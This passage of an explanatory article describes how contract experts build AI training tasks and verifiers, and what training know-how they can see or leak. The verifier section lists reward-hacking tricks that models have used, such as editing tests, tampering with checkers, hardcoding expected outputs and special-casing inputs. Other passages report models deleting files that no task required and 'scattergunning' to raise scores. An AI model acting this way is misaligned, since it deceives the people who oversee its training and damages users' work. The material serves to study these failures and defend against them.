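# What outside experts who build AI training tasks can learn and carry away

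## Who builds training tasks, and why they count as insiders

Training tasks are exercises that AI companies use to improve a language model after it has learned to predict text. The model might have to work out a tanker company's liability from a folder of emails and contracts, or repair a faulty program. Each task comes with a way to score the result. The laboratories that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, write some of these tasks themselves and buy many more from data vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI. The vendors pay lawyers, doctors, bankers, engineers and other professionals by the hour or by the task to write them. These contractors work remotely on short contracts, and many never learn which laboratory their work is for. They still see part of what that laboratory knows about training models, which it has commercial reasons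 to keep from rivals.

### How a model learns from a task

After a model learns to predict text, it goes through post-training, which shapes what it can do and how it behaves. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something, receives a score, and is adjusted slightly toward whatever scored well. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute eighteen months of OpenAI's progress, from o1 to the GPT-5 series, to post-training alone. They say these models all share one base model.

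In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, the chief executive of Mercor, described how one training task was built. Lawyers from large firms wrote a scenario based on a project they had worked on and outlined its data room, the store of messages, emails and files that a legal team would consult. AI models helped to fill in the documents, and Mercor loaded them into copies of Google's office software. The result is an environment, a simulated workplace in which a model can open files and use applications. A task adds a prompt, in this case a question about one company's maximum liability, and a verifier, a method of scoring the model's attempt. For program code, the verifier can be a unit test, a short piece of code that checks whether the model's code gives the right output. For a legal memo, it is usually a rubric, a written list of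 criteria that a second model applies to the answer one by one. According to Contrary Research, rubrics in the first version of Mercor's own professional test had 29 criteria on average.

Training then runs in a loop. The model makes many attempts at one task (Foody's example has a hundred), which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The verifier scores the full record of each attempt, called a trajectory, and the training program adjusts the model to make the steps in high-scoring trajectories more likely.

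One common method compares each score with the average of its group. If a model tries a task sixteen times and succeeds twice, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.125. Each success is 0.875 above the average and each failure is 0.125 below it, so the adjustment pushes the model strongly towards what it did in the two successes and weakly away from what it did in the failures. If all sixteen attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. This fits Foody's rule of thumb that the ideal task is one the model fails on a single try but solves once or twice in sixteen. Somebody therefore has to know the limits of the current model's ability fairly precisely.

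Training on good tasks can improve a model substantially. Foody reported that Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open model, on 1,800 tasks with about $500,000 of computing, and that the model's corporate law score rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. Mercor sells such tasks and wrote the test, so the result needs outside confirmation.

### From crowd labels to expert tasks

Laboratories used to buy simpler work. From about 2020, by Foody's account, large crowds of modestly paid workers wrote sample answers for models to imitate, or picked the better of two responses. Dzieza's feature for The Verge and New York Magazine (2026), reposted as *你可能會是下個目標*, reports that models trained on this kind of grading became very good at sounding clever but stayed too unreliable to be useful. Software was the exception because a computer can check whether code runs, so models could improve by trial and error. Financial analysis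 and advertising copy have no such test, so the laboratories began paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work.

Foody dates the shift to around 2024. Mercor's first big project of the new kind was for "deep research" agents, which search the web and write reports. Experts wrote the rubrics, and the agents' only tool was search. Environments with whole sets of office applications followed in 2025. Foody now expects tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours.

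Models help write rubrics, and Kourabi and Patel see promise in the idea, but Foody objects that a model cannot reliably list its own mistakes. It might get only half the criteria right, and that much noise spoils the training. A laboratory trying to push a model past its present limit needs a person who can already do the work, and that person spends the day looking at exactly what the model gets wrong.

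### Laboratory, vendor, contractor

People across the industry described a typical order to Dzieza. A laboratory finds that its model is poor at chemistry, for example, and pays a vendor to find chemists. The chemists write tasks until there are enough for a batch. Work stops while the laboratory trains on the batch and checks the effect. It then resumes with changed instructions, narrows to organic chemistry, or ends.

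The vendor divides the labour further within a project. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida who writes prompts about fictional pupils as part of a 40-person Mercor team. A second team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds supporting information. Kozak estimates that the whole project involves several hundred people, perhaps more.

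Besides the large vendors, more than 35 small firms build environments. By Kourabi and Patel's count, most have fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. These firms sell copies of well-known websites for about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Mercor charges $50 to $10,000 a task, and Foody mentioned laboratories that might take 50,000 tasks a month.

The most obvious reason to outsource is the range of expertise that laboratories need. Dzieza collected job listings for chefs, police sergeants, archivists and wildlife-conservation scientists, and one for an expert in the humour of young North American teenagers. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* adds dermatologists at up to $250 an hour and poets at up to $150. No laboratory would hire all these people as staff when it needs them for only a few weeks.

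Vendors also recruit quickly. Recruiting firms take months to find specialists, according to Contrary Research, whereas Mercor screens applicants in a 20-minute video interview with an AI system and reuses the result for later projects. One contractor in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* saw her project's workforce triple soon after she joined.

It is less clear whether using outsiders saves money. Contractors get no paid leave or overtime, and a vendor can drop them the day a project stops. Kourabi and Patel think that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment firms partly to push prices down. But vendors take a margin. Citing The Information, 茄子 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* that Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors, and OpenAI is building its own data team partly to avoid paying outsiders the rest. OpenAI already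 has a private contractor platform called Feather. xAI has hired its "AI tutors" directly from the start.

This chain matters for secrecy because labs deliberately share knowledge with vendors, and the same vendors serve competing labs. Kourabi and Patel write that Anthropic is often a new environment firm's first customer and sometimes gives it tips on building environments. Mercor's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Surge AI works for several of them too, and Kourabi and Patel believe it also sells to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai. A lab can also buy part of a vendor that serves its rivals. According to Contrary Research, OpenAI and Google stopped working with Scale AI when Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. However, The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* (2026) still lists both as clients of Outlier,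 Scale's platform for freelancers.

The business has grown quickly. Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Foody claimed $3 billion in gross annualized revenue and more than 100 customers in a post reproduced in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026). Despite the number of customers, about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models at issue here.

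### How many people do this work

Published head counts differ by a factor of several thousand because they count different things. Mercor alone has published at least four. Foody told Fast Company that Mercor's network held over 100,000 experts, and Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* repeats that figure. The company's own page, *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, gives the number on the platform as "millions".

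| Vendor | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | about 30,000 | people working in a given week | Dzieza |
| Mercor | over 30,000 | contractors it hired during 2025 | Mint |
| Mercor | over 100,000 | experts in its network | Dagens PS |
| Mercor | "millions" | experts on its platform | Mercor |
| Mercor | about 5,000 | people on one project for Meta | Dzieza |
| Mercor | 2.5 million | hours of expert work, second quarter of 2026 | Sequoia Capital |
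| Scale AI (Outlier) | over 900,000 | freelancers on the platform, over no stated period | The Straits Times |
| Surge AI | about 1 million | annotators in its network | Contrary Research |
| Turing | over 3 million | software developers in its pool | Contrary Research |
| Handshake | 18 million | students and alumni on its recruiting site, whether or not they train AI | Contrary Research |

Adding these counts together would overstate the number of workers. People who wait for work at one vendor sign up with others, and a name on a list may belong to someone who failed the interview or never got a project. The figure for hours is a useful check. Over thirteen weeks, 2.5 million hours is roughly 4,800 full-time jobs at forty hours a week, or a little over six hours a week for each of 30,000 people, although the figures for hours and people come from different months.

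For secrecy, the number of people matters more than the hours they work, since someone who works six hours a week has still read the project's instructions. The most useful figure would be how many different people have ever had access to a given laboratory's projects, but none of these counts gives it. That total must be well above the weekly figure, because projects keep stopping and starting with new recruits.

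### Why a contractor is an insider

In security work, an insider is anyone an organization has given access to something it protects, whether or not they are an employee. According to Contrary Research, a contractor must pass an identity check and a background check and sign an agreement on confidentiality and intellectual property before starting on a Mercor project. Some projects also require a login for the client's tools, such as its Slack channels. These contractors don't need to break in, unlike the outsiders who carried out the supply-chain attack on Mercor in March 2026.

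Insider risk is the chance that a person with authorized access causes harm through it, whether deliberately, carelessly or because someone else manipulates them. Scale AI, a vendor, alleges deliberate harm in a lawsuit it filed against Mercor in September 2025. It claims that a former employee downloaded confidential documents on customer strategy before moving to Mercor. A contractor could also download a folder of rubrics before leaving.

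Carelessness probably accounts for more cases, though nobody has published a count. One retail expert told Dzieza that when her time limit per task fell from eight hours to three and a half, she switched off the vendor's monitoring software and pasted her prompt into Copilot and ChatGPT for help making it harder. She was trying to keep her job, but she sent unreleased training material to two outside services.

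Manipulation requires a third party, such as someone who poses as a recruiter and asks an applicant to describe their last project in detail. This may be easier in this industry than elsewhere, because genuine offers arrive as LinkedIn messages from unfamiliar companies, followed by an interview with a synthetic voice. One of the writers in Dzieza's feature at first thought Mercor's real offer was a scam.

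A contractor could also sabotage a laboratory's model by spoiling the data, for example by writing criteria that reward wrong answers. Careful checking of the work can catch this. Quality checks don't help against loss of secrecy, the subject here, because the data stays intact while its content reaches someone else.

Both artefacts and know-how can get out. Artefacts are things people can copy, such as prompts, rubrics, data rooms, trajectories and written instructions. A copy is exact and can be used without the person who made the original, and a laboratory can, at least in principle, record who opened the original. Post-training know-how is knowledge of which tasks to build, how to score them and how to use them in training. Some of it is in documents, but much of it stays in people's heads. In Foody's example, writing a verifier for a slide deck requires knowing the ten or so good ways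 to build the deck and the dozens of ways to get it wrong, then finding criteria that score a hundred different attempts as a human judge would. A contractor who has learned to do that can do it again for another client without taking any files.

A laboratory's know-how is hard to separate from a contractor's own. A lawyer, for example, already knows the law when the project begins, but gains practice in turning legal judgement into criteria that a grading model applies consistently, and a sense of which legal questions the current model fails.

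That second kind of knowledge can become outdated quickly. A linguist who had written rubrics for a year told Dzieza that by late 2025 the model no longer failed on the obscure theories and Indigenous languages he relied on, and that his output had fallen from three or four rubrics a week to one if he was lucky. Methods seem to keep their value somewhat longer. Foody told his audience he was willing to explain how experts had built the deep research tasks only because the work was a couple of years old and "no longer super confidential".

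## What each role in task building can see

Outsiders can see some of a laboratory's plans before they sign a contract, because vendors have to advertise for people. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) cites reports by The Information and Bloomberg that OpenAI was using Juilliard music students to teach a model to compose, and former investment bankers to teach it entry-level Wall Street work. When the linguist in Dzieza's feature ran out of projects, he found vendors asking only for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers. Such listings show roughly which skills the laboratories want next. Contractors who get the job see more, and how much more depends on their role.

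Dzieza's article, published in The Verge and New York Magazine in March 2026, is the fullest account of those roles. He interviewed more than 30 workers, most of whom used pseudonyms for fear of retaliation. Many had lost pay or projects and were angry with the vendors. But their descriptions of the work agree with what Mercor has published about building its own test, and Mercor has no reason to help its critics. Neither source covers what a contractor could deduce about the laboratory, so any claim about that is an inference from what was on the screen.

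### Building the simulated workplace

Mercor calls its first stage world-building. A world is all the messages and files of one simulated workplace. Dzieza describes teams of lawyers, consultants, teachers or bankers who get their own email, calendars and chat, role-play a project and produce a hundred or more documents. In one project, a fictional mining company was considering a move into data centres. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes the same procedure for a test that Mercor has made public. Team members took roles such as partner and associate, one expert played the customer, and each project ran for five to ten days. The average world contained 166 files, which a model could reach through nine applications.

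World-builders can infer which profession the customer is interested in, which applications the model has to operate and roughly how large a project it should handle. They may never see a model, because the finished documents go to another team. References to teams such as Management Consulting World No. 133 also suggested to workers that hundreds or even thousands of people were involved.

The choice of profession can mislead a contractor, though. Foody told Sequoia Capital's audience that Mercor has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ready-made datasets, which it sells to several customers alongside its custom work. A ready-made world reflects what Mercor expects to sell, and a contractor who doesn't know the client can't easily tell it from a world that one laboratory ordered.

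### Finding tasks that the model fails

Another team tries to write questions about these documents that a model gets wrong, which workers call stumpers. The writer sends a prompt, reads the model's answer, changes the prompt and tries again. One worker told Dzieza that this was much harder than it sounded. Models do fail in unexpected ways. They may answer advanced physics questions but tell a traveller to change trains between lines that don't connect.

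After a few weeks of writing prompts meant to stump a model, a contractor has a good idea of its weaknesses in one field. The prompts it answers correctly show what it can already do. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and firms that build training environments for Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter. One researcher told them that a very heavy user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, may be better at finding the limits of current models than an AI researcher. A contractor can therefore become good at finding those limits without training in machine learning.

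How sensitive the experts' knowledge is depends on which model they tested. For *APEX-Agents*, they chose from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were already on sale, so anyone with a subscription could have looked for the same failures. A laboratory ordering tasks for its next model would do better to test them on the version it is training, and an expert writing tasks to stump that version would see an unreleased system. Laboratories plausibly do this, but the workers' accounts don't settle it. Katya, a former content marketer in Dzieza's feature, for example, never learned whose models she used on her first project.

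### Writing down what a good answer is

Each task on that project took Katya several hours. She wrote a prompt, then the ideal response, then a detailed list of criteria. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, whose essay Longreads excerpts, typed her rubrics into Airtable, an online spreadsheet.

The public copy of Mercor's test on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, includes examples of such criteria. In one law task, a company called TAC wants to know how two contract templates handle the cost of tariffs. One criterion is "States that Template1 is superior for insulating TAC from tariff exposure". Another criterion requires the answer to mention a legal risk of lending against collateral. A grading model marks each criterion as met or not met.

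Vidgen and colleagues told their experts to limit rubrics to what an answer must contain. The rubrics have one to ten criteria, about four on average, compared with 29 in Mercor's earlier test. Someone who wrote rubrics for both would know that the company had tried both long checklists and short lists of essentials, and for which kinds of task. On a laboratory's project, an expert can learn from the rubric instructions what the laboratory counts as a good answer and what it leaves out. If a medical rubric has five criteria on the diagnosis and none on bedside manner, the writer knows the training will reward only the first.

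Dzieza also met people who write only the ideal answer, or "golden output". Others have to write a reasoning trace, which explains every step they took to reach the answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. They need guidance on how the model should think, such as when to check a figure, how long to pursue a doubtful idea and when to stop. This guidance may reveal more about the laboratory's methods than the finished answer does, although nobody has published an example from a confidential project.

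The type of work experts are given is ambiguous evidence of how a laboratory trains its models, and even an order for thousands of reasoning traces is weak evidence. A laboratory can train a model to imitate a golden output, or use the output only to check that the scoring works. Vidgen and colleagues used theirs to check the scoring, running the grading model over all 480 golden outputs and confirming that it marked every criterion correctly. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories behind the leaders tend to prefer imitation because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

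### Reviewing answers and checking scores

Reviewers see work by many people. Some grade rubrics, and others use them to grade a model's answers. The roles can overlap, and in Vidgen and colleagues' project the same experts worked as contributors and reviewers. Experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks also did 96 of the 480 from scratch, and they found a minor fault in a tenth of those 96. If a model never solves a task, a human success in this kind of blind test also shows that the task is possible and that the failure is due to the model.

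Fowler used to queue on a 24-hour Zoom call to talk through tasks with a reviewer. A reviewer on those calls presumably hears the same difficulties from dozens of writers and learns which ones come from the writer and which from the model.

Other reviewers read conversations with real users. On her second project, Katya scored chats that seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English, rating the tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. In *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025), four contractors told Business Insider that unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar projects for other companies. Meta replied that it deliberately limits what personal information contractors see. The privacy problem is separate from the loss of training secrets, but the report is relevant here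 because the four contractors could compare Meta's practice with that of its competitors.

Reviewers who work more directly for a laboratory may see even more. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, Khaleda Khan describes six months as a trainer at xAI. She traced how its chatbot, Grok, reached its answers and corrected fabricated facts in them, especially about politics, crime and breaking news. She also worked on its Hindi and Urdu. Anyone in that job would know which subjects the model was unreliable on and some of the languages the company was working on.

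A different group checks the scores. Foody described the procedure to Sequoia Capital's audience as trajectory analysis. Mercor runs the model it wants to improve ten times on a task and scores each attempt. People and automated checkers then check whether the better attempts got the higher scores. Vidgen and colleagues measured how often experts and the grading model agreed on 60 tasks. The experts made 747 judgements on single criteria without seeing the grading model's verdicts. The model's verdicts differed from theirs in 11 cases, with seven criteria wrongly passed and four wrongly failed.

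People who read trajectories see how a model works as well as what it answers. Vidgen and colleagues found that Kimi K2 Thinking hit the 250-step limit in nearly 30% of its attempts, often because it kept repeating the same actions. A few models, most often GPT-5.2, deleted files although no task required it. These habits don't necessarily show in the final answer. If the viewing software displays everything the model received, the checker can also read the model's standing instructions. Reading trajectories on a laboratory's project is probably the closest an outside expert gets to an unreleased model.

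Score checkers also learn where the scoring can go wrong. In July 2026, Mercor found that models were gaining points through what it called scattergunning. Its revised test gives no credit for noncommittal answers (Mercor, 2026). For about two months, anyone at Mercor who was aware of the problem knew how to raise a model's score without improving its work.

### Coding the verifier

Engineers write the scoring code for tasks that a computer can check. In simple cases, a program can compare the number at the end of a mathematical answer with the right one, run tests on code, or compare the final state of a database with what it should be after the model has used a tool (AI Engineer, 2026). The hard part is preventing reward hacking, in which a model passes the check without doing the work.

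A.Team's *How to staff the engineering under an RL roadmap* lists forms of reward hacking that models have used in programming tasks. They edit the tests, interfere with the checking code as it runs, write the expected output straight into a file or add a special case for an input they recognise. A.Team hires out senior engineers, so it has an interest in making the job sound difficult. Barber and Denain's interviewees also named reward hacking as a leading concern. Some sell environments and have a similar interest, but others work at the laboratories that buy them. One interviewee mentioned models that looked up a solution or found it in a later version of the same code.

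The usual defences are fairly simple. The engineer keeps the verifier where the model can't write to it, holds back some test cases, looks for changes to the checking code and randomizes the inputs. A.Team also recommends testing, after every change to the environment, that a reference solution passes and a program that does nothing fails. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for programming agents, describes the same two checks, so the idea is public.

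An engineer on a confidential project learns which tricks the laboratory's model has tried and which defence stopped each one. Much of this may never be written down. According to A.Team, nobody writes an explanation of why the fourth version of a grader exists for the benefit of a contractor who will soon leave. A.Team's engineers commit code directly to the customer's repository, so they can also see some of the software around the verifier, including the system that stores trajectories. On one engagement, with a company that builds environments and training infrastructure, 193 of them started work.

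### Running the project

Team leads and vendor managers see less of each task but much more of the customer's order. They can compare the instructions for one batch with those for the next and guess what the first batch didn't fix. Senior staff also know the commercial side. Foody said that customers come to Mercor with a goal, such as leading a particular public ranking, and Mercor works out how many tasks that would take and what the result is worth to the customer.

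Laboratories evidently think their orders reveal their training priorities. Barber and Denain list keeping those priorities confidential among the reasons for building tasks in-house. Laboratories also tell vendors as little as they can. A senior employee of a large data company told Dzieza that customers "want to keep us in the dark", although sometimes the laboratory itself doesn't yet know what data it needs.

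| Role | On the screen (reported) | What it can reveal (inferred) | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-builder | Project scenario, shared mail and chat, a hundred or more documents | Target professions, applications, size of projects | Dzieza; Vidgen and colleagues |
| Stumper writer | Draft prompts and the model's attempts | Present weaknesses, possibly of an unreleased model | Dzieza; Vidgen and colleagues |
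| Rubric writer | Prompt, ideal answer, list of criteria | What the laboratory rewards and ignores | Dzieza; Hugging Face |
| Writer of model answers and reasoning traces | Task, plus the answer or reasoning to write | How the model should present its work and think | Dzieza |
| Reviewer | Other people's tasks, model answers, sometimes users' chats | Recurring failures, languages, markets | Reuters Institute; Smith |
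| Score checker | Trajectories and their scores | Working habits of the model, errors in the scoring | Sequoia Capital; Vidgen and colleagues |
| Verifier engineer | Scoring code, trial runs, trajectories | Tricks the model has tried, defences against them | A.Team |
| Team lead or vendor manager | Orders and changed instructions, batch by batch | Priorities, budget, changes of direction | Dzieza; Sequoia Capital |

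### One legal task from start to finish

The legal environment that Foody presented shows how these pieces of knowledge relate. It is public, so nobody learned a secret by working on it, but Mercor says it developed much of the technology with the laboratories. The task is to compare the maximum total liability of Sterling Oil Tankers International Limited with that of Cooper Jefferies Energy Corporation under the Oil and Petroleum Act. Foody didn't describe the model's mistakes or show the rubric, so suppose that the correct figure depends on an exception in the Act that applies only because of a date mentioned in one email.

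The lawyer who outlined the data room, down to the sizes of the files, knows that the customer wants a model that can work through this kind of dispute. She put the email in the data room, but unless she also works on a later stage, she doesn't know whether any model finds it.

The first version of the question pointed to the exception, and the model answered correctly. When the person who wrote it took out the hint, the model cited the right section of the Act but overlooked the email. He now knows that this model can apply a statute but doesn't always search the correspondence for facts that change the result. He can test the idea on an insurance policy or a lease, for any client.

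The rubric writer turns the answer into criteria. One might require the correct sum for Sterling, another the correct sum for Cooper Jefferies, and a third a statement that the exception applies. She follows instructions to decide whether a memo with the right sums but no mention of the exception should pass, and those instructions are the customer's standard for legal work. The colleague who writes the model answer learns how long the memo should be and whether the sum comes first. If he also writes a reasoning trace, he learns whether the model should read every email before it opens the Act.

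A reviewer sees this task beside many others and notices that the model also misses buried dates in tax and employment cases, so the weakness is general and not limited to maritime law. The score checker reads ten attempts. In six the model never opened the email, in three it opened the email but didn't use the date, and in one it reached the right sum through a coincidence in its arithmetic and got a full score. She learns how the model fails and that the rubric needs another criterion. The engineer knows how the software extracts the memo for grading and how he stopped the model from finding the answer file.

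The project manager may never have read the Act, but he knows that the customer ordered several hundred tasks of this type, rejected half of the first batch as too easy and then asked for longer email threads.

A single folder can hold a good part of the knowledge these eight people produced. In the current version of Mercor's test on Hugging Face, each task's directory contains the instruction, the model's configuration, a solution and the grader, and the same package includes the files of the simulated workplace. Someone with access to the finished package can learn from these files without interviewing the eight. But the package doesn't record failed attempts or explain why the writers rejected other versions of the question.

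### Pass rates and the limits of a model

The project manager in this example could see that the customer found half the tasks too easy. Behind such a verdict is usually a pass rate, the share of attempts in which the model succeeds. Pass@1 is the chance that a model solves a task in a single attempt. Pass@16 is the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, all sixteen fail with probability (1 − *p*)^16, so

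pass@16 = 1 − (1 − *p*)^16.

If a model solves a task one time in sixteen on average, its pass@1 is about 6% and its pass@16 is 64%. If it solves the task one time in eight, pass@16 rises to 88%. Foody recommends such tasks, since a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed.

Tasks that the model solves half the time would give a stronger signal by this method. With eight successes in sixteen attempts, each success is 0.5 above the group average and each failure is 0.5 below it, so the distances add up to 8. With one success in sixteen, they add up to less than 2. But the model already has the skill needed for the half-solved task and will soon have nothing more to learn from it. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task at a pass rate of about 70%. Barber and Denain put the typical cost of a task at $200 to $2,000, so it makes sense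 to buy some that will stay difficult for longer. The same interviewee wanted a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the impossible ones can become learnable as the model improves.

Several interviewees gave a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. That is well below Foody's figure, but both can be reasonable because a laboratory that can pay for more attempts can use harder tasks. By the formula, at a pass rate of 2%, 16 attempts all fail 72% of the time, while 128 attempts all fail about 8% of the time. A laboratory's minimum pass rate is therefore a rough clue to how much computing it uses on each task.

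The general rule is public. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's report on its model of that name, states that the team kept general agent tasks only if the model solved them at least once in a hundred attempts, which left 4,417 tasks. The *IQuest-Q1* team runs a model repeatedly to estimate difficulty, makes easy tasks harder and keeps valid tasks that expose failures. Both teams generated these tasks largely by machine, so few outside experts would have seen the results.

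The verdicts on particular tasks are more sensitive, as Vidgen and colleagues' results show. GPT-5.2 solved 40% of their tasks at least once in eight attempts and 11% all eight times. It therefore solved 29% of the benchmark, about 139 tasks, on some attempts but not all, and these are the tasks it could learn from in groups of eight attempts. A list of them would show where its abilities ended. Its average score for a single attempt, 23%, hides the large difference between tasks it could nearly do and tasks it couldn't do at all. If every task had been equally difficult, a model with that average would have solved 88% of them at least once in eight attempts, rather than 40%.

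A contractor who sees the acceptance rule and the verdicts on her own tasks has a small part of such a list. One verdict is weak evidence, because a model that solves a task one time in eight still fails all sixteen attempts about 12% of the time. From thirty verdicts on related tasks, she could tell fairly well which kinds of contract the model can read and which it can't. Even without the numbers, contractors can notice the model improving. The linguist who ran out of questions that the model couldn't answer was in effect measuring its progress in his subject.

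This information also goes out of date. In September 2026 Mercor reported that Claude Fable 5.1 solved 68.6% of the tasks in the revised test on a single attempt, while no model in the original paper exceeded 24%. The two versions are scored differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but many tasks that showed the limit of what models could do in January no longer do.

### What contractors normally do not see

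The laboratory makes many decisions between receiving a task and releasing a better model, and contractors don't observe them. No worker in Dzieza's feature describes seeing the training program or the results of a training run. Environment firms have the same problem. When Barber and Denain asked one founder whether customers used his company's environments for reinforcement learning or to produce examples for imitation, he thought that would be pretty hard to answer, so an hourly contractor is unlikely to know.

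The training algorithm usually stays with the company that does the training. Mercor (2026) reported in January that Applied Compute had used its own proprietary system to train a model on 874 of Mercor's tasks. The experts could have written all of those tasks without learning how the system used scores to change the model. Some laboratories publish papers on their algorithms, which anyone can read, and a contractor learns little more about them from the job.

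A contractor also wouldn't see the data mixture, the proportions in which a laboratory combines different types of training material. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports 50,275 tasks for searching the web, 24,667 for repairing software, 5,908 for solving problems with code and 4,417 for general work with tools. A lawyer writing tasks for a laboratory that keeps such numbers private can't tell whether her project is a tenth of the total or a thousandth. She might guess from the number of people in the chat channel, but that count leaves out other vendors, in-house teams and tasks that models write.

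The weight of each score is also hidden, even from the person who wrote the rubric. Suppose a memo meets three criteria out of four. In Vidgen and colleagues' public ranking, it scores zero because all the criteria are essential. They note that the share of criteria met, here 75%, can be more useful for training because it rewards partial progress. A laboratory might use either number, or count one criterion twice, and the rubric would look the same to its author.

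Contractors rarely learn whether the laboratory used their task, and almost never whether it helped, so they have to rely on indirect signs. If a project resumes with a request for more of the same, the first batch probably did some good. If the new instructions describe a different kind of task, the first batch may have failed, or it may have succeeded so well that the laboratory has moved on. Dzieza's sources say a project may stop altogether because the laboratory has enough data, has chosen another vendor or has dropped the purchase. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined. A few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled, but she never found out why.

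## How knowledge leaves with a contractor

Between February and April 2026, vendors hired and dismissed the screenwriter Ruth Fowler on seven projects across four platforms. In the extract on Longreads, she describes suddenly losing access to the interface, the Slack channel and the Google documents while she was typing a rubric. A vendor can end a contractor's access that quickly, but it can't take back what the contractor has already saved, pasted elsewhere, told a friend or learned.

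### Copied files and screenshots

A contractor who copies files keeps the most detail. A project's written instructions may be worth more than the files for any single task because they apply to a whole batch. Downloading a folder usually leaves a log entry. Photographing the screen with a phone leaves no record on the vendor's systems, but it is slow for more than a few pages.

Nobody has publicly documented an expert contractor passing a folder of tasks to a rival lab. Scale AI's lawsuit against Mercor comes close, but it concerns a former employee and documents about customers, and Scale's claims are still allegations.

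Individual tasks have become public. *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?*, an article by Palazzolo in The Information, includes a question that OpenAI had put to scores of biology PhDs. The question asked for a summary of the laboratory methods available before August 2024 for measuring the effects of many genetic variants on gene expression at once. The text could have come from one of the PhDs, a vendor or OpenAI itself. A competitor could learn from it that OpenAI wanted its reasoning models to survey experimental methods as of a fixed date, but would need the rubric to learn what OpenAI counted as a good survey.

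Sudden lockouts may encourage copying. A contractor who has lost access six times has a reason to save the instructions for the seventh project while she can still open them, even if only to do the next job better. This is plausible, but no worker has publicly described doing it.

### Text pasted into a chatbot

The best-documented leak by an expert contractor appears in Dzieza's feature. A retail expert was writing requests for analytics dashboards, which were meant to make a model fail. As her time limit shrank, she switched off her monitoring software, put her prompt into Copilot and ChatGPT, and asked, "How can I work this so you guys can't answer it?" She then asked another chatbot whether the prompt sounded AI-written and, if so, to make it sound more human.

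Three chatbots therefore received the draft of an unreleased training task, and she told two of them what it was for. They didn't receive the finished rubric or, as far as her account shows, the client's name. If the client was OpenAI, part of the leak went back to the client. A competitor running one of the other chatbots would have to find her message among an enormous number of ordinary ones to learn anything. The client probably loses almost nothing from one such conversation. If hundreds of people on a project do the same, the chatbot's provider holds a scattered sample of a rival's tasks, though nobody has shown that a provider has looked for one.

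Vendors are badly placed to notice when contractors share task materials with a chatbot. They forbid chatbots because their customers pay for human expertise, and because models trained on machine-written text gradually get worse. Their quality checks therefore look for AI writing in submitted work. A contractor who pastes a rubric into a chatbot, asks which criterion is vague and then rewrites it herself will pass those checks, even though she has disclosed the rubric to the chatbot's provider.

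No published study measures how often expert contractors use chatbots for their work, but there are figures for people paid to fill in online surveys. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) ran a five-minute survey on two sites that recruit such people, Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They suspected chatbot use if someone copied a passage of the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least once for every open question, or admitted to using AI. On Prolific, 8% of 50 participants met at least one of these criteria, as did 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk.

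The difference between the sites is too large to treat either figure as a general rate. Data quality on Mechanical Turk was a known problem long before chatbots, and 41% of the participants there had closely related internet addresses, which may mean they were working together. Xu and Malkin also could not confirm their suspicions. Their method misses anyone who gives the chatbot a screenshot and pastes in only one or two answers.

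When the researchers asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well. At least 27.5% of participants there may still have used a chatbot, and some had apparently disabled the script that recorded their typing. Suspected users weren't faster than the others, so a vendor can't rely on completion times to find them.

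*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 44 of 100 researchers who had paid online workers for written answers said they had seen signs of chatbot use. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, which suggests that newer researchers miss some of it. These figures count researchers who noticed chatbot use at least once, so they don't show what share of workers used chatbots.

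Expert contractors have more to lose than survey-takers if they use a chatbot for their work, because they earn more and can lose the job if a vendor catches them. But their tasks take hours, and some must meet shrinking deadlines, which gives them more reason to use one. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable* reports that people in Brazil doing content work for Meta through the vendor Appen used ChatGPT to help them classify material, often because they were under the same pressure and lacked adequate guidelines.

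### Forums and group chats

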